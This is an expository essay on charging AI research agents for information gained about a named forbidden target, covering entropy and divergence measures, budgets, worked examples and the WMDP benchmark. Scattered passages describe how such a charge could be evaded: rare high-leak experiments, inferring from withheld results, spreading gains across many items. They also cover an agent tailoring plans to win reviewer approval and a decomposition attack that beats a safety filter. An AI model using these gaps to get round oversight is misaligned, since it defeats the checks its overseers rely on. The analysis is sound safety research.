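# Charging AI research agents for information gained about forbidden targets

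## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A research agent is an AI system that chooses its own experiments, searches and computations to answer questions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 24 working agents, most of which run on large language models. The more ambitious ones pick a problem, write code, run the experiment, analyse the result and draft a paper about it. Such an agent decides what to find out next, and some of what it could find out may be dangerous.

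One proposed safeguard charges an AI research agent for what it learns about a forbidden target, T, an unknown quantity that the designers name and the agent must not learn. The agent may research anything else. After each step, a program calculates how much that step revealed about T and assigns a charge, which is zero if the step revealed nothing about T. The designers can subtract the charge from the reward that trains the agent, or they can add up the charges and stop the agent when the total reaches a budget.

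The obvious alternative to the charge is a list of banned topics or actions. *TinyScientist* (2025), a framework for building research agents, takes a similar approach, with a checker that screens out potentially harmful research. But an agent can usually gain the same knowledge in many ways, and a ban may not cover them all. *Failures of throttling logical information*, an essay from the AI Alignment Forum, makes this point about computations: if one piece of code is forbidden, other code can do the same job, and if data is forbidden in one format, another format will serve. Because a ban applies to one act at a time, it can also miss ten experiments that each look harmless but together reveal what none would alone. The charge depends on what the agent knows afterwards, so in principle the route makes no difference. Bans also block too much, since they close off a whole topic even when the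 particular question would have revealed nothing about T.

Another option is to keep the knowledge out from the start. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, recommends curating training data, splitting up what a system can retrieve, and monitoring systems for attempts to get more. These measures restrict sources, but an agent that can run experiments will eventually produce some of the restricted knowledge itself, and a charge would cover that knowledge. In a simulation that Luuk presents as an illustration, not a model of deployed systems, a perfectly efficient agent that started with a tenth of the relevant knowledge needed about 902 units of time to complete its discoveries when each test was slow, as in a physical laboratory, and 9.4 units when tests ran at digital speed.

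### Counting bits

An example with a meaningless target helps show how the cost function works. The target, T, is one of 1,024 equally likely codes. The target distribution is the list of T's possible values, with the probability of each before the research starts. The prior is the set of probabilities held before a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the set held after it.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about T:

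H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If 1,024 codes are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A result that rules out half the codes leaves 512 and lowers the entropy to 9 bits, so it reveals 1 bit. Ten results that each rule out half the remaining codes identify the code.

Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far a particular result has moved the beliefs. For a posterior q and a prior p,

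D(q‖p) = Σ q(t) log₂ [q(t)/p(t)]

The halving doubles each surviving code's probability from 1/1,024 to 1/512, so the divergence is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the beliefs have not changed.

Mutual information is the average version, which one can work out before seeing the result. If O is the outcome of an experiment, then

I(T;O) = H(T) − H(T|O)

where H(T|O) is the entropy that remains on average once O is known. The same number comes out if one takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence for each possible outcome and averages them. Suppose a test reports whether the code lies in the first quarter of the list. A yes has probability 1/4 and reveals 2 bits; a no has probability 3/4 and reveals log₂(4/3), about 0.415 bits. The mutual information is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or roughly 0.81 bits.

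The last idea is the data-processing inequality. If someone computes S from O, using nothing else that bears on T, then I(T;S) ≤ I(T;O). If the code is written as ten binary digits, a file containing the first three carries 3 bits about T. A summary that keeps only the first digit carries 1 bit, and no analysis of the file can produce a fourth bit. This means one could meter evidence when it reaches the agent and ignore the thousands of calculations that follow. But the inequality applies to what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could extract, and a real agent can get better at guessing T just by thinking about evidence it already holds.

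### Budgets and prices

Once each step has a charge, the agent faces a standard kind of constrained decision problem. Let r be the reward at each step and c the charge. The designers want a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next step, that will

maximize E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ b

where E is the average over everything that might happen and b is the budget in bits. The price form drops the constraint and deducts the charge instead:

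maximize E[Σ r − λ Σ c]

Here λ is the reward the agent loses per bit, called a Lagrange multiplier in constrained optimization. If λ is 2, an experiment that earns 5 units of reward and reveals one bit about the code is worth doing, because it leaves 3 units, but one that earns 1 unit for the same bit is not. Under standard conditions, some value of λ leads to the same behaviour as a given budget, and in practice people often look for that value by raising λ whenever the agent exceeds the budget.

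Because the constraint limits only the average charge, a single run can exceed b. With b = 3, a policy that reads the entire code in 30% of runs and learns nothing in the rest has an expected charge of exactly 3 bits, so it satisfies the constraint. Preventing any single run from revealing the whole code requires a cap that holds in every run.

### Where the idea came from

Much of the early thinking concerned a different target, the human beings who operate the AI. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) proposed "knowledge metering", which means controlling the information that a learning system takes in so that it could, for example, become a superb engineer while knowing nothing about politics. Drexler's best example is vocabulary. However intelligent a system is, it cannot guess Chinese words from sources that contain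 no language, so designers can keep it from learning them by leaving them out and monitoring its inputs. Most knowledge is harder to keep out. Drexler warned that designers have to count what a system could infer as well as what it reads, and that how much it could infer about the everyday world may be very hard to judge.

*Thoughts on Human Models*, another forum essay, gives reasons to keep an AI ignorant about people. In one example, a system designs a city's transit network and human reviewers inspect the design. If the system knows a lot about what reviewers approve of, a good-looking design is weaker evidence of a good one, because the system may have fitted its output to the reviewers. The essay also argues that if a system turns out to have bugs, its makers are better off when the mutual information between its knowledge and human preferences is low. *Failures of throttling logical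 information* came closest to a working charge, with an overseer that vetoes computations that reveal too much about the operator, though its author came to see the exercise mostly as a hunt for flaws.

*Censoring out-of-domain representations* suggested training one network to erase any forbidden knowledge that a second network can extract from the first network's internal state, but only knowledge beyond the level of some simple model already known to be safe. The technique came from *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, a machine-learning paper about removing sensitive variables, such as identifying information, from data. One commenter objected that the second network needs a very specific definition of what is off limits. That seems right, and it explains why the proposal requires a named T with a list of possible values, which "human psychology" lacks.

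The forum proposal *Jan Kulveit's corrigibility thoughts distilled* uses the same measure for another purpose. It describes penalizing an AI for mutual information with distant parts of the world, such as an asteroid, to discourage it from grabbing resources. Mutual information is symmetric, so it rises whether the AI studies the asteroid or mines it. If the AI mines it, the AI's state then predicts the asteroid's state. A charge meant to measure only learning therefore works best when T is something the agent cannot change, such as a code set before the research began.

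Privacy research supplied the most usable form of the mathematics. *Privacy-Constrained Policies via Mutual Information Regularized Policy Gradients* (2020) sets up almost exactly the constrained problem above, with a bound on the mutual information between an agent's actions and a sensitive variable such as a person's location or health. *adaPARL* (2023) uses an adjustable weight between 0 and 1 to balance a system's usefulness against what its actions leak to an eavesdropper. Both methods allow the agent to know the secret and limit only how much an observer can work out.

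### Learning, disclosing, and changing what others know

That difference is easy to miss because the formulas look the same. If the agent works out all ten digits of the code and prints nothing, it has learned 10 bits and disclosed none. This is a complete success under the privacy methods but a complete failure under the charge.

Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018), in *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge*, describe a case where the choice between the two standards decides whether a job is possible. A robot inspects a nuclear site to see whether it complies with a treaty. Where the robot should take its measurement depends on whether the reactor is a pebble bed or a breeder, which is secret. The robot cannot do the inspection if it is forbidden to learn the reactor type, so Zhang and colleagues let it learn the type and plan what it divulges. This case is a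 problem for proposals to charge for learning. If the two types are equally likely, learning the secret gains the robot only one bit, but a budget of zero would still make the inspection impossible.

Limiting disclosure is sometimes not enough. Zhang and Shell (2018), in *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems*, study a puzzle that O'Kane posed in 2008, in which a robot tracks a panda through a reserve while poachers try to obtain the robot's data. The poachers may have compromised the robot, so forgetting or blurring what it has sensed would not protect the panda's location. The robot has to avoid learning the precise location in the first place. This limits the agent's own learning, and it is the closest of the privacy problems here to the proposal, although it measures knowledge by the size of the region where the panda might be and doesn't use probabilities.

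In the one-dimensional version, the robot must keep that region, an interval, between a minimum width for privacy and a maximum width for usefulness. Zhang and Shell prove that some pairs of limits are impossible to meet even when the minimum is below the maximum. For example, suppose the interval must stay between 8 and 9 metres wide, and the panda's movement adds 2 metres of uncertainty per step. After one step the interval is 10 to 11 metres wide, which is too vague. A sensor reading that splits it in half leaves 5 to 5.5 metres, which is too precise, and a finer sensor only makes smaller pieces. An agent charged for information could meet the same problem when the available experiments provide information only in large amounts.

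A cap on learning gives some protection against disclosure. If the agent's outputs depend on T only through the evidence it has seen, the data-processing inequality implies that they cannot contain more information about T than that evidence did. But this limit applies only to a reader who has no other relevant information. For example, a file might contain the code scrambled with a random ten-digit key. The file reveals 0 bits to an agent without the key, so the charge is zero. If the agent passes the file to a colleague who has the key, the colleague learns all 10 bits.

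In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title phrase for changes in what agents know or believe that nobody specified as part of the objective. These changes need not involve a secret. An AI system can leave people with false beliefs, as when it moves something without telling them, leave them ignorant, or give them a true belief that harms them. They tested a remedy in a small simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks and a human comes in afterwards. The robot's reward included an estimate of how well the human would do next, given what the human could and could not see. In one test, a robot without this term left a cupboard open, and the human saw the food inside, did not know it had expired, ate it and fell ill, which carried a penalty of 8 points. With the term, the robot took the extra step of closing the door. In a talk with the same title,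 McIlraith (2023) argued that such effects may be more dangerous than physical ones, because nobody can inspect another person's beliefs.

The proposed charge measures only the agent's own knowledge of one named quantity. A designer who also cares about leaks or misled colleagues would have to add separate terms for them.

### How far anyone has carried it out

The closest thing to a working version of the proposal rewards belief change instead of charging for it. In *AutoDiscovery*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) built a research agent that asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment on a dataset, shows the model the result and asks again. The agent then computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of beliefs, and a hypothesis earns a reward when the model's belief has crossed 50% in either direction. Over 21 real datasets,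 with 500 hypotheses allowed on each, the method found 5 to 29% more results that met this standard of surprise than rival search strategies did, and experts found about two-thirds of these surprising too. So a measure of belief change can steer a real research agent, at least when the aim is to find more. Reversing the sign of the reward and applying it only to beliefs about T would produce something recognizably like the proposed charge. A follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026), points out that the original scheme compares each result with beliefs that ignore earlier discoveries, and so counts variations on an old finding as new ones. A charge built the same way would charge the agent more than once for essentially the same finding.

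Budgets for research agents also exist, but they cover other things. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that try to improve AI systems, charges for the resources an agent consumes. Every service checks the remaining balance before it does any work and records the cost afterwards, and when the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. *MaD Physics* (2026) gives an agent a fixed, non-renewable budget and charges it for each observation of an unknown physical system. Neither price depends on what the agent learns about a forbidden target, so of two observations that cost the same, one could reveal nothing about the code and the other all of it.

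The measure, the accounting and the constrained training each exist separately. No published system seems to combine them to charge a research agent for what it learns about a named target, though one could easily have gone unnoticed in a field this busy. Outsiders would also need a record of what the agent saw to check such a charge, but Ding and colleagues found that only 38% of the 24 systems they examined release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

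## Turning a change in belief into a charge

A charge needs a formula that takes the agent's beliefs about T before and after a step and returns a number. We assume for now that someone can measure those beliefs, which is itself a hard problem. The usual formulas give the same number when a result rules out half of 1,024 equally likely codes, but different numbers when some values of T are more likely or more dangerous than others, or when an experiment has a rare result that reveals far more than its usual one.

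The simplest candidate is the log-ratio for the true answer. If the true value of T had probability p before the step and q after it, the charge is log₂(q/p), so a ninefold rise in probability gives a charge of 3.17 bits. The posterior shift, or Kullback–Leibler divergence D(q‖p), averages this log-ratio over every possible value of T, weighting each by its probability after the step. Mutual information averages the posterior shift over the step's possible results.

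Economists already use mutual information as a charge for learning. In models of rational inattention, which go back to Christopher Sims, people incur a cost for what they learn before making a decision. In *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2023) write the standard version of this cost as mutual information.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, start from the same sum but keep only the terms for forbidden answers:

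Σ q(t) log₂[q(t)/p(t)], over forbidden t only

This one-sided measure was designed to score what an outside user learns from a language model's answers. But the formula uses only the beliefs before and after, so it can also score what an agent learns for itself. If every value of T is forbidden, the measure equals the posterior shift.

The table applies these formulas, in bits, to five changes of belief. In the first two rows, T has one forbidden answer, which is true, and one harmless answer. The next two rows concern an agent that audits a program with eight modules. The program initially has a 50% chance of having no flaw, which is the harmless answer, and a 1/16 chance of a flaw in each module. In the last row, all three possible answers are forbidden, with probabilities of 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, and the result rules out the first.

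| Change in belief | Fall in entropy | Posterior shift | Log-ratio for the true answer | One-sided charge | Highest confidence in a forbidden answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden answer goes from 10% to 90% | 0 | 2.54 | 3.17 | 2.85 | 90% |
| Forbidden answer goes from 0.1% to 0.9% | −0.06 | 0.02 | 3.17 | 0.03 | 0.9% |
| Audit shows there is no flaw | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Audit finds the flaw in module 3 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 100% |
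| Result rules out the favourite of three | −0.33 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 50% |

### When learning raises uncertainty

Charging for the fall in entropy after a particular result can go badly wrong, even though it seems natural because mutual information is an average fall in entropy. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses the case in the last row, which it credits to Bielova. The secret is 00, 10 or 11, and a program reveals whether it is 00. When the answer is no, the observer learns that the first digit is 1, yet entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1 bit because there are now two equally likely candidates instead of one strong favourite. A charge based on entropy would credit the agent with a third of a bit for learning this.

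The posterior shift is 3 bits. Soares and colleagues trace the error to the way the entropy formula scores the old beliefs. It uses their 7/8 probability for 00, although in this run 00 was never possible. The posterior shift instead scores the old beliefs against the better-informed new ones. The first row of the table shows the error even more plainly, because the agent's belief moves from 10% to 90% but the entropy does not change.

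The discrepancy disappears on average over many runs. In Bielova's example, the secret turns out to be 00 seven times in eight, and both formulas average 0.54 bits. In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) call two measures that agree on average in this way "coupled", and prove that every valid measure of information is coupled with exactly one measure of uncertainty. Kullback–Leibler divergence is coupled with entropy. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision, and show that this is equivalent to meeting three conditions: the measure is never negative, it is zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged, and the order in which someone reads two pieces of news doesn't affect the total on average.

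The test about order rules out the plain difference between the two probabilities, which is the formula many people would try first. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) uses that difference to describe what a database might reveal about one person, and calculates that under one privacy guarantee an observer's belief can jump by at most 46 percentage points, for example from 27% to 73%. The difference is easy to understand, but as a running charge it depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Suppose a yes/no target is at even odds and a test is right 75% of the time. If the agent runs the test and then learns the answer, its belief moves by 0.25 and then, on average, by 0.375, for a total of 0.625. If it goes straight to the answer, its belief moves by only 0.5, and running the test afterwards adds nothing. The agent would therefore be charged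 less for taking the whole secret at once. The posterior shift totals 1 bit on average in either order.

Squared differences, paired with variance, also pass the tests, so Frankel and Kamenica give no reason to insist on bits. Calling a measure "valid" means only that somebody facing some decision would value the news at that amount, not that the measure tracks harm.

### Charging only for the truth

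The log-ratio is 3.17 bits both for a rise from 10% to 90%, which takes the agent from probably wrong to probably right, and for a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which leaves it almost as ignorant as before. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the final belief, which gives charges of about 2.85 bits (0.9 × 3.17) and 0.03 bits (0.009 × 3.17). The posterior shift also weights by the final belief, so it separates the two cases about as well.

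The low charge for the smaller rise isn't obviously right, though. Three ninefold rises in a row would take the agent from 0.1% to 73%, so whether the charge is right depends largely on how charges add up over many steps.

A more practical drawback of the log-ratio is that calculating it requires knowing the true answer. Designers who plant a code know the answer, but those worried about an undiscovered hazard don't, so they can use only formulas based on beliefs. The one-sided measure works in both cases because the forbidden answers can be the single correct option in a multiple-choice test or a whole set of answers, any of which might be true.

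There is still a case for checking beliefs against the truth. *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric* (2012) argues that measures of reduced uncertainty ignore reality, because they don't register whether the observer has moved towards or away from the right answer. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a health database answers a yes/no query truthfully two-thirds of the time and falsely the rest. The truth is no but the database returns yes, so an observer who started at even odds now gives the right answer a probability of only 1/3. The log-ratio is −0.58 bits, which gives the observer a refund for having been misled, while the posterior shift is 0.08 bits, which gives a small charge.

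The small charge seems better for a forbidden target. The agent ran a test that bears on T, and nobody watching its beliefs could tell that this run had misled it. If the agent got refunds for misleading results, it would also have more budget to repeat the test, and repetition would eventually reveal the truth.

In the same example, the company adds a second layer of noise that changes half of the yes answers to no, which makes the output less informative on average, as the data-processing inequality requires. But in a run where the truth is no, the first layer may return yes and the second may change that to no. The observer then gives the right answer a probability of 5/9, and the log-ratio is +0.15 bits, whereas the first layer's output alone would have given −0.58 bits. Because the inequality holds for averages but can fail in a single run, designers who charge for realized changes can't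 assume that reading a summary always incurs a smaller charge than reading the original evidence.

### Answers that do no harm

Mutual information treats all values of T alike, so the agent is charged for becoming certain that a program has no flaw, just as it is for becoming certain of a flaw. Yet most people would want the auditing agent to be able to report that a program is safe. A complete audit has an expected charge of 2.5 bits. The clean result contributes half a bit of that, because it has a probability of 1/2 and a posterior shift of 1 bit. If the posterior shift were capped at half a bit, the agent couldn't accept a clean result.

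The one-sided measure drops the term for the harmless answer. The charge is then zero for a clean result and still 4 bits for a located flaw, so the expected charge for the audit falls to 2 bits. Glukhov and colleagues depart from mutual information for the same reason: someone who becomes certain of a permissible answer has done nothing wrong, but would violate a limit on mutual information. The designers must sort the answers into forbidden and harmless beforehand, which may be the harder job.

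The one-sided charge for a single result can also be negative. If a partial audit raises the probability of "no flaw" from 50% to 75% and halves the probability of a flaw in each module, the charge is −0.25 bits, so the agent gets budget back. A full audit that clears the program returns no budget, so the agent gets more for partial evidence that the program has no flaw than for conclusive evidence. The expected charge is never negative, so the agent can't plan to gain budget this way, but it could gain some in a lucky run.

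Adding (p − q)/ln 2 for each forbidden answer would remove the negative values. This term leaves the expected charge unchanged, because beliefs that follow the evidence correctly don't rise or fall on average. With it, the charge is 0.11 bits for the partial audit and 0.72 bits for the clean result. But the one-sided measure was meant to avoid charging for clean results.

A different approach would set a separate charge for each ordered pair of possible answers. Lipnowski and Ravid describe an information cost of this kind, which Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proposed. Each pair has a weight that sets the charge for evidence favouring one answer over the other. A designer could set a high charge for telling one flawed module from another and a low charge for concluding that nothing is wrong. The charge can become infinite when evidence rules an answer out completely. That might suit a secret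 that the agent must never pin down, but the weights would need careful setting, or the agent could not rule out even one code in 1,024.

The simplest decision problem in Frankel and Kamenica suggests another form for the charge. Someone acts only if their belief exceeds a threshold, so news has value only if it moves the belief across that threshold. With a threshold of 60%, a move from 50% to 90% is worth 0.3 and a move from 61% to 90% is worth nothing. If the danger is that somebody will act on a forbidden answer, this charge arguably fits the danger better than a charge in bits. But it would be zero for anything the agent learns while its belief stays below the threshold.

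### Capping confidence or capping information

A confidence cap limits the probability that the agent may give to any one answer, but it does not assign a charge to each step. *Securing Databases from Probabilistic Inference* (2017) defines such caps for databases. Each rule requires certain users' belief in a statement to stay below a threshold. Thresholds can differ between statements, so a designer could set stricter limits for the most harmful answers.

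Erdemir, Dragotti and Gündüz (2022), in *Active Privacy-Utility Trade-off Against Inference in Time-Series Data Sharing*, use a secret with three values to show what a confidence cap leaves out. An observer might hold the beliefs (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) or (1/2, 1/2, 0). The cap treats them alike because the highest probability is 1/2 in both. Their entropies are 1.5 bits and 1 bit, and the second is lower because the observer has ruled out a value.

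The gap can be much larger when the secret has more possible values. An agent that has narrowed 1,024 codes to three has learned 8.4 bits, and will find the secret if it can try all three. It still satisfies a 50% cap, because it gives no code a probability above 34%.

A cap on information has the opposite weakness. It works poorly for targets with few values, because no yes/no question can have more than 1 bit of entropy. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) acknowledges this limitation in its own measure, a close relative of mutual information. If Alice reveals to Bob whether she has a stigmatized disease, the measure counts exactly one bit, however serious the disclosure, because Bob already had a fairly good chance of guessing correctly. An agent with a 3-bit allowance could learn the answer to any yes/no question, whereas a 90% confidence cap would at least keep it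 from being sure.

Erdemir and colleagues also compared a confidence cap with a cap on mutual information in simulation. They consider someone with a wearable device who chooses which sensor's reading to share at each moment. The readings should quickly reveal one thing, such as the type of exercise, and conceal another, such as whether the person smokes. They trained a separate sharing policy under each cap. On synthetic data with three possible secrets, the policies gave similar results, but the one with the confidence cap was better at hiding the true value. They attribute this to mutual information constraining every possible value of the secret, including the false ones.

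This is fairly weak evidence for confidence caps in general. The test measured how often an observer could guess the secret, which is very close to what a confidence cap controls directly. There is also no obvious way to make the two caps equally strict, because the confidence cap is a probability and the information cap is a number of bits. A designer could use both, with the information cap to stop the agent from narrowing a long list and the confidence cap to stop it from identifying the answer in a short one.

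### Before the step or after it

Soares and colleagues write that mutual information, the expected figure, helps someone decide whether to run a system at all, since it is available before the agent acts. The posterior shift, the realized figure, is available only afterwards, and they write that it helps a monitor decide whether to let a run continue.

Research agents can already calculate how much an experiment should reduce their uncertainty. *Designing Informative Actions* (2026) scores possible experiments by the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty about which of several mechanisms is at work, divided by the experiment's cost. Readings can take only five values, and an assumed noise model gives the probability of each reading under each mechanism. The agent favors experiments with high scores, but the same calculation would give a charge if the forbidden target, T, replaced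 the mechanism.

The expected charge can hide rare, large leaks. Suppose an experiment reveals the entire 10-bit code once in 1,000 runs and nothing otherwise. Its expected charge is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01 bits, but the realized charge is 10 bits in the run that reveals the code. An agent allowed 1 bit of expected charge can run the experiment 100 times, with nearly a 10% chance of learning the code. *Information-theoretic Estimation of the Risk of Privacy Leaks* (2025) similarly warns that privacy breaches can happen even if the mutual information is small.

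Any guess at the code is an experiment of this kind. If the agent tests whether the code is number 17, a yes has a probability of 1/1,024 and reveals all 10 bits, while a no reveals about 0.001 bits. The expected charge is 0.011 bits.

The realized charge gets the amount right but comes too late, because the agent already knows the code by the time the program records 10 bits. The program can then end the run, lower the reward or stop the agent from passing anything on, but it can't undo the learning unless someone erases what the agent remembers.

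Choosing between realized and expected charges doesn't affect the agent's average reward if the designers deduct a fixed amount of reward per bit and the program has the right probabilities for the results, because realized charges then average out to the expected charge. The choice matters a great deal if the designers set a cap instead, because a cap on the expected charge still lets a single run reveal the whole code.

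However the program calculates the charge, how much an agent learns also depends on its rewards. Lipnowski and Ravid prove that, for a given cost of information, one can approximate almost any pattern of choices that the cost permits by choosing suitable rewards. An agent that maximizes its reward will learn the code if knowing it adds more reward than the charge takes away.

The designers can also look ahead at the worst possible result instead of the average. *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Mardziel, Magill and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that keeps a running model of what someone querying a database believes. In a technical report on the method, *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies*, the system refuses any query that could raise that person's knowledge above a threshold. The same rule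 for a research agent would block the experiment before it starts, even though 999 runs in 1,000 would be harmless.

A refusal is safe only if it doesn't depend on the experiment's result, because otherwise the agent can learn from the refusal. Suppose the program runs the experiment first and withholds the result only if it reveals too much. If it reports every no and withholds every yes, the agent can infer a yes when it gets no answer about code 17, and it still learns all 10 bits.

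*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) offers a range of options between the average and the worst case. It defines the leakage of a single result as the largest log-ratio that result produces for any value of the secret. A designer can limit this leakage for every possible result, for all but a small fraction δ of results, or on average. The average is of 2 raised to the power of the leakage in bits, so large leaks weigh heavily.

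For the experiment that reveals the code once in 1,000 runs, the worst-case leakage is 10 bits. If δ is 0.001, the experiment passes any limit, because the one bad result falls within the allowance. The average is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 1,024 = 2.023, which means the experiment roughly doubles the agent's chance of naming the code in one try, from 1 in 1,024 to about 2 in 1,024. On the logarithmic scale, this is about 1.02 bits, a hundred times the mutual information.

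The worst-case limit would forbid many ordinary experiments, since even a weak test may have some improbable result that reveals a lot. The allowance for rare results is more permissive, but Saeidian and colleagues show that later processing of the output can break it. For instance, if a summary combines a rare, revealing result with a common one just under the limit, the combined result can exceed the limit and is no longer rare. Averages, even ones that weight large leaks heavily, can still hide a result that reveals the whole secret. In one of their examples, two experiments on a secret with three equally likely values both score 1 bit on such an average, but every result of the first leaves the most likely value with a probability of 2/3, while the second reveals the secret completely in one run out of six.

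Every check made before the step also depends on a list of possible results. An unlisted result adds nothing to the expected charge or the worst case, yet a research agent is useful partly because it finds things nobody listed. The realized charge can account for an unlisted result if someone can then work out how probable it was under each value of T.

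## Deciding what counts as the forbidden target

All of these formulas assume that T has already been defined. To define it, the designers need a list of its possible values, a prior probability for each one, and a decision about which values the agent must not learn. This is quick for a planted code, but for a real hazard every part is a judgement call, and two reasonable definitions of T can lead to charges for the same discovery that differ by a factor of a thousand.

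### Questions and forbidden answers

Glukhov and colleagues represent forbidden knowledge as a set of questions, each with its own set of forbidden answers. For example, the forbidden answers to a request for malware are all the texts that contain working malware. The agent may know the question and learn any answer outside the forbidden set.

This suits hazards that consist of many separate facts, because the designers can add or remove a question without changing the rest. Open-ended questions are harder because nobody can list, for example, every text that contains working malware. The designers need a test for whether a given text belongs in the set, and they also have to decide which answers count as the same. Suppose a harmful program has 20 variables, and each is equally likely to have either of two names. If every combination of names counts as a separate value, T gains 20 bits of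 uncertainty that have nothing to do with the harm, and an agent that learned only the names would be charged for all 20.

### How the wording changes the charge

Suppose an agent is screening a million candidates, such as chemical compounds, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of having some dangerous property, independently of the others. Call a candidate that has the property a working candidate. The most natural T is the full map, which records for every candidate whether it works. The uncertainty about each candidate is

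−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.0114 bits

so the whole map holds about 11,400 bits. Learning that one particular candidate works raises its probability from 1/1,000 to 1, which is a charge of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. That is less than a thousandth of the map.

A cap at 1% of the map gives no protection if one working candidate is enough to do harm. It allows 114 bits, enough for the agent to learn of 11 working candidates. Even an agent that tested candidates at random could test about 10,000 before reaching the cap, and about ten of those would work.

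The table shows how the charge for the same discovery, that one particular candidate works, changes with how the designers word T. In the second row, they have sorted the candidates into 1,000 families of 1,000. In the third row, every candidate is equally likely to be the best.

| Wording of T | Uncertainty at the start (bits) | Charge for the discovery (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which candidates work? | 11,400 | 10 |
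| Which families contain a working candidate? | 949 | 0.66 |
| Which candidate works best? | 19.9 | 0.0085 |
| Does any candidate work? | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The last wording fails because everyone is already almost certain that at least one of a million candidates works. The third fails because a working candidate has only a one-in-1,000 chance of being the best, so finding one gives very little information about which is best. A sensible person might use either wording to describe the hazard.

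One fix is to base the cap on the smallest harmful discovery instead of the size of the map. If T is the full map, the cap must then be below 10 bits. But each candidate that fails a test also reveals about 0.0014 bits, so a 5-bit cap would stop the agent after it had ruled out roughly 3,500 candidates, even if it had learned nothing dangerous. The one-sided measure avoids this because it doesn't count failed tests toward the cap.

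Another repair uses the form that Glukhov and colleagues propose, which gives each candidate its own question and limit. These limits can miss information spread across many candidates. Suppose the agent discovers a pattern that raises the probability for 1,000 candidates from 0.1% to 10% each. The posterior shift for any one of them is about half a bit, which a 1-bit limit per candidate would allow. Yet the agent can now expect to find a working candidate in about ten tests instead of about a thousand. The designers would also need a limit on the total across all questions.

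A harmful part of T can also be very small compared with the rest. Imagine an agent that submits plans to a human reviewer, who replies with either "yes" alone or "no" and an explanation. The designers don't want the agent to predict the reviewer, so they make the whole reply T. At first the agent thinks a yes and a no are equally likely, and a no could come with any of 1,024 equally likely explanations, so its uncertainty is 6 bits. If it then works out that the reply will be no, its uncertainty rises to 10 bits, because it still can't tell which explanation will come. But an agent that wants to get a bad plan approved needs to predict only the yes or no, and it can keep drafting plans until it expects a yes. A rule that requires the agent to stay very uncertain about the reply would miss this, so the yes-or-no part has to be a separate target.

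### Multiple-choice questions as a stand-in

The usual stand-in for dangerous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions with four options each about biology, chemistry and computer security. Academics and consultants wrote it at a cost of more than $200,000, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). That paper reports 4,157 questions, but the set now in use has 3,668, going by the figures in *ICCU* (2026), a paper on getting models to withhold such knowledge.

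A list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so Li and colleagues instead wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to those facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them. They wanted models to keep their knowledge of textbook biology and general computer security. They also favoured questions about knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, because removing defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, would make a model less useful to the people who prevent harm.

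They had held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, so they could check how well the substitute worked. Two language models scored about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after "unlearning", a kind of training that removes knowledge from a model. This is decent evidence that the public questions track the sensitive ones when a model loses most of a field at once. It is weaker evidence about a research agent, which chooses what to learn and might reach a dangerous answer without learning the proxies. In the ten-digit code example, if the designers charge only for the first digit, an agent that learns the other nine gains 9 of the 10 bits and is charged nothing.

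Glukhov and colleagues used WMDP to measure what one model learns from another. An attacking model split a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, put them to a larger model and combined the replies. The researchers scored the attacker's change in belief with their one-sided measure. On biology questions that a safety filter had flagged, one attacking model averaged 0.95 with this method and 0.43 with a standard jailbreak, which tries to get the larger model to answer the forbidden question outright. So T can be a set of multiple-choice questions, and the information gained about it can be measured.

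The number of bits depends heavily on the question's format, though. The answer to a four-choice question holds at most 2 bits. If 1,024 answers were equally plausible before anyone saw the options, the fact itself holds 10 bits, and printing the four options reveals 8 of them.

The true figure is often below 2 bits because the options contain clues. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 of the 1,273 questions that all three got right, leaving a harder set of 868. A charge of 2 bits is therefore often based on the wrong prior. If the agent can already give the correct option a probability of 50%, learning the answer for certain reveals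 only 1 bit.

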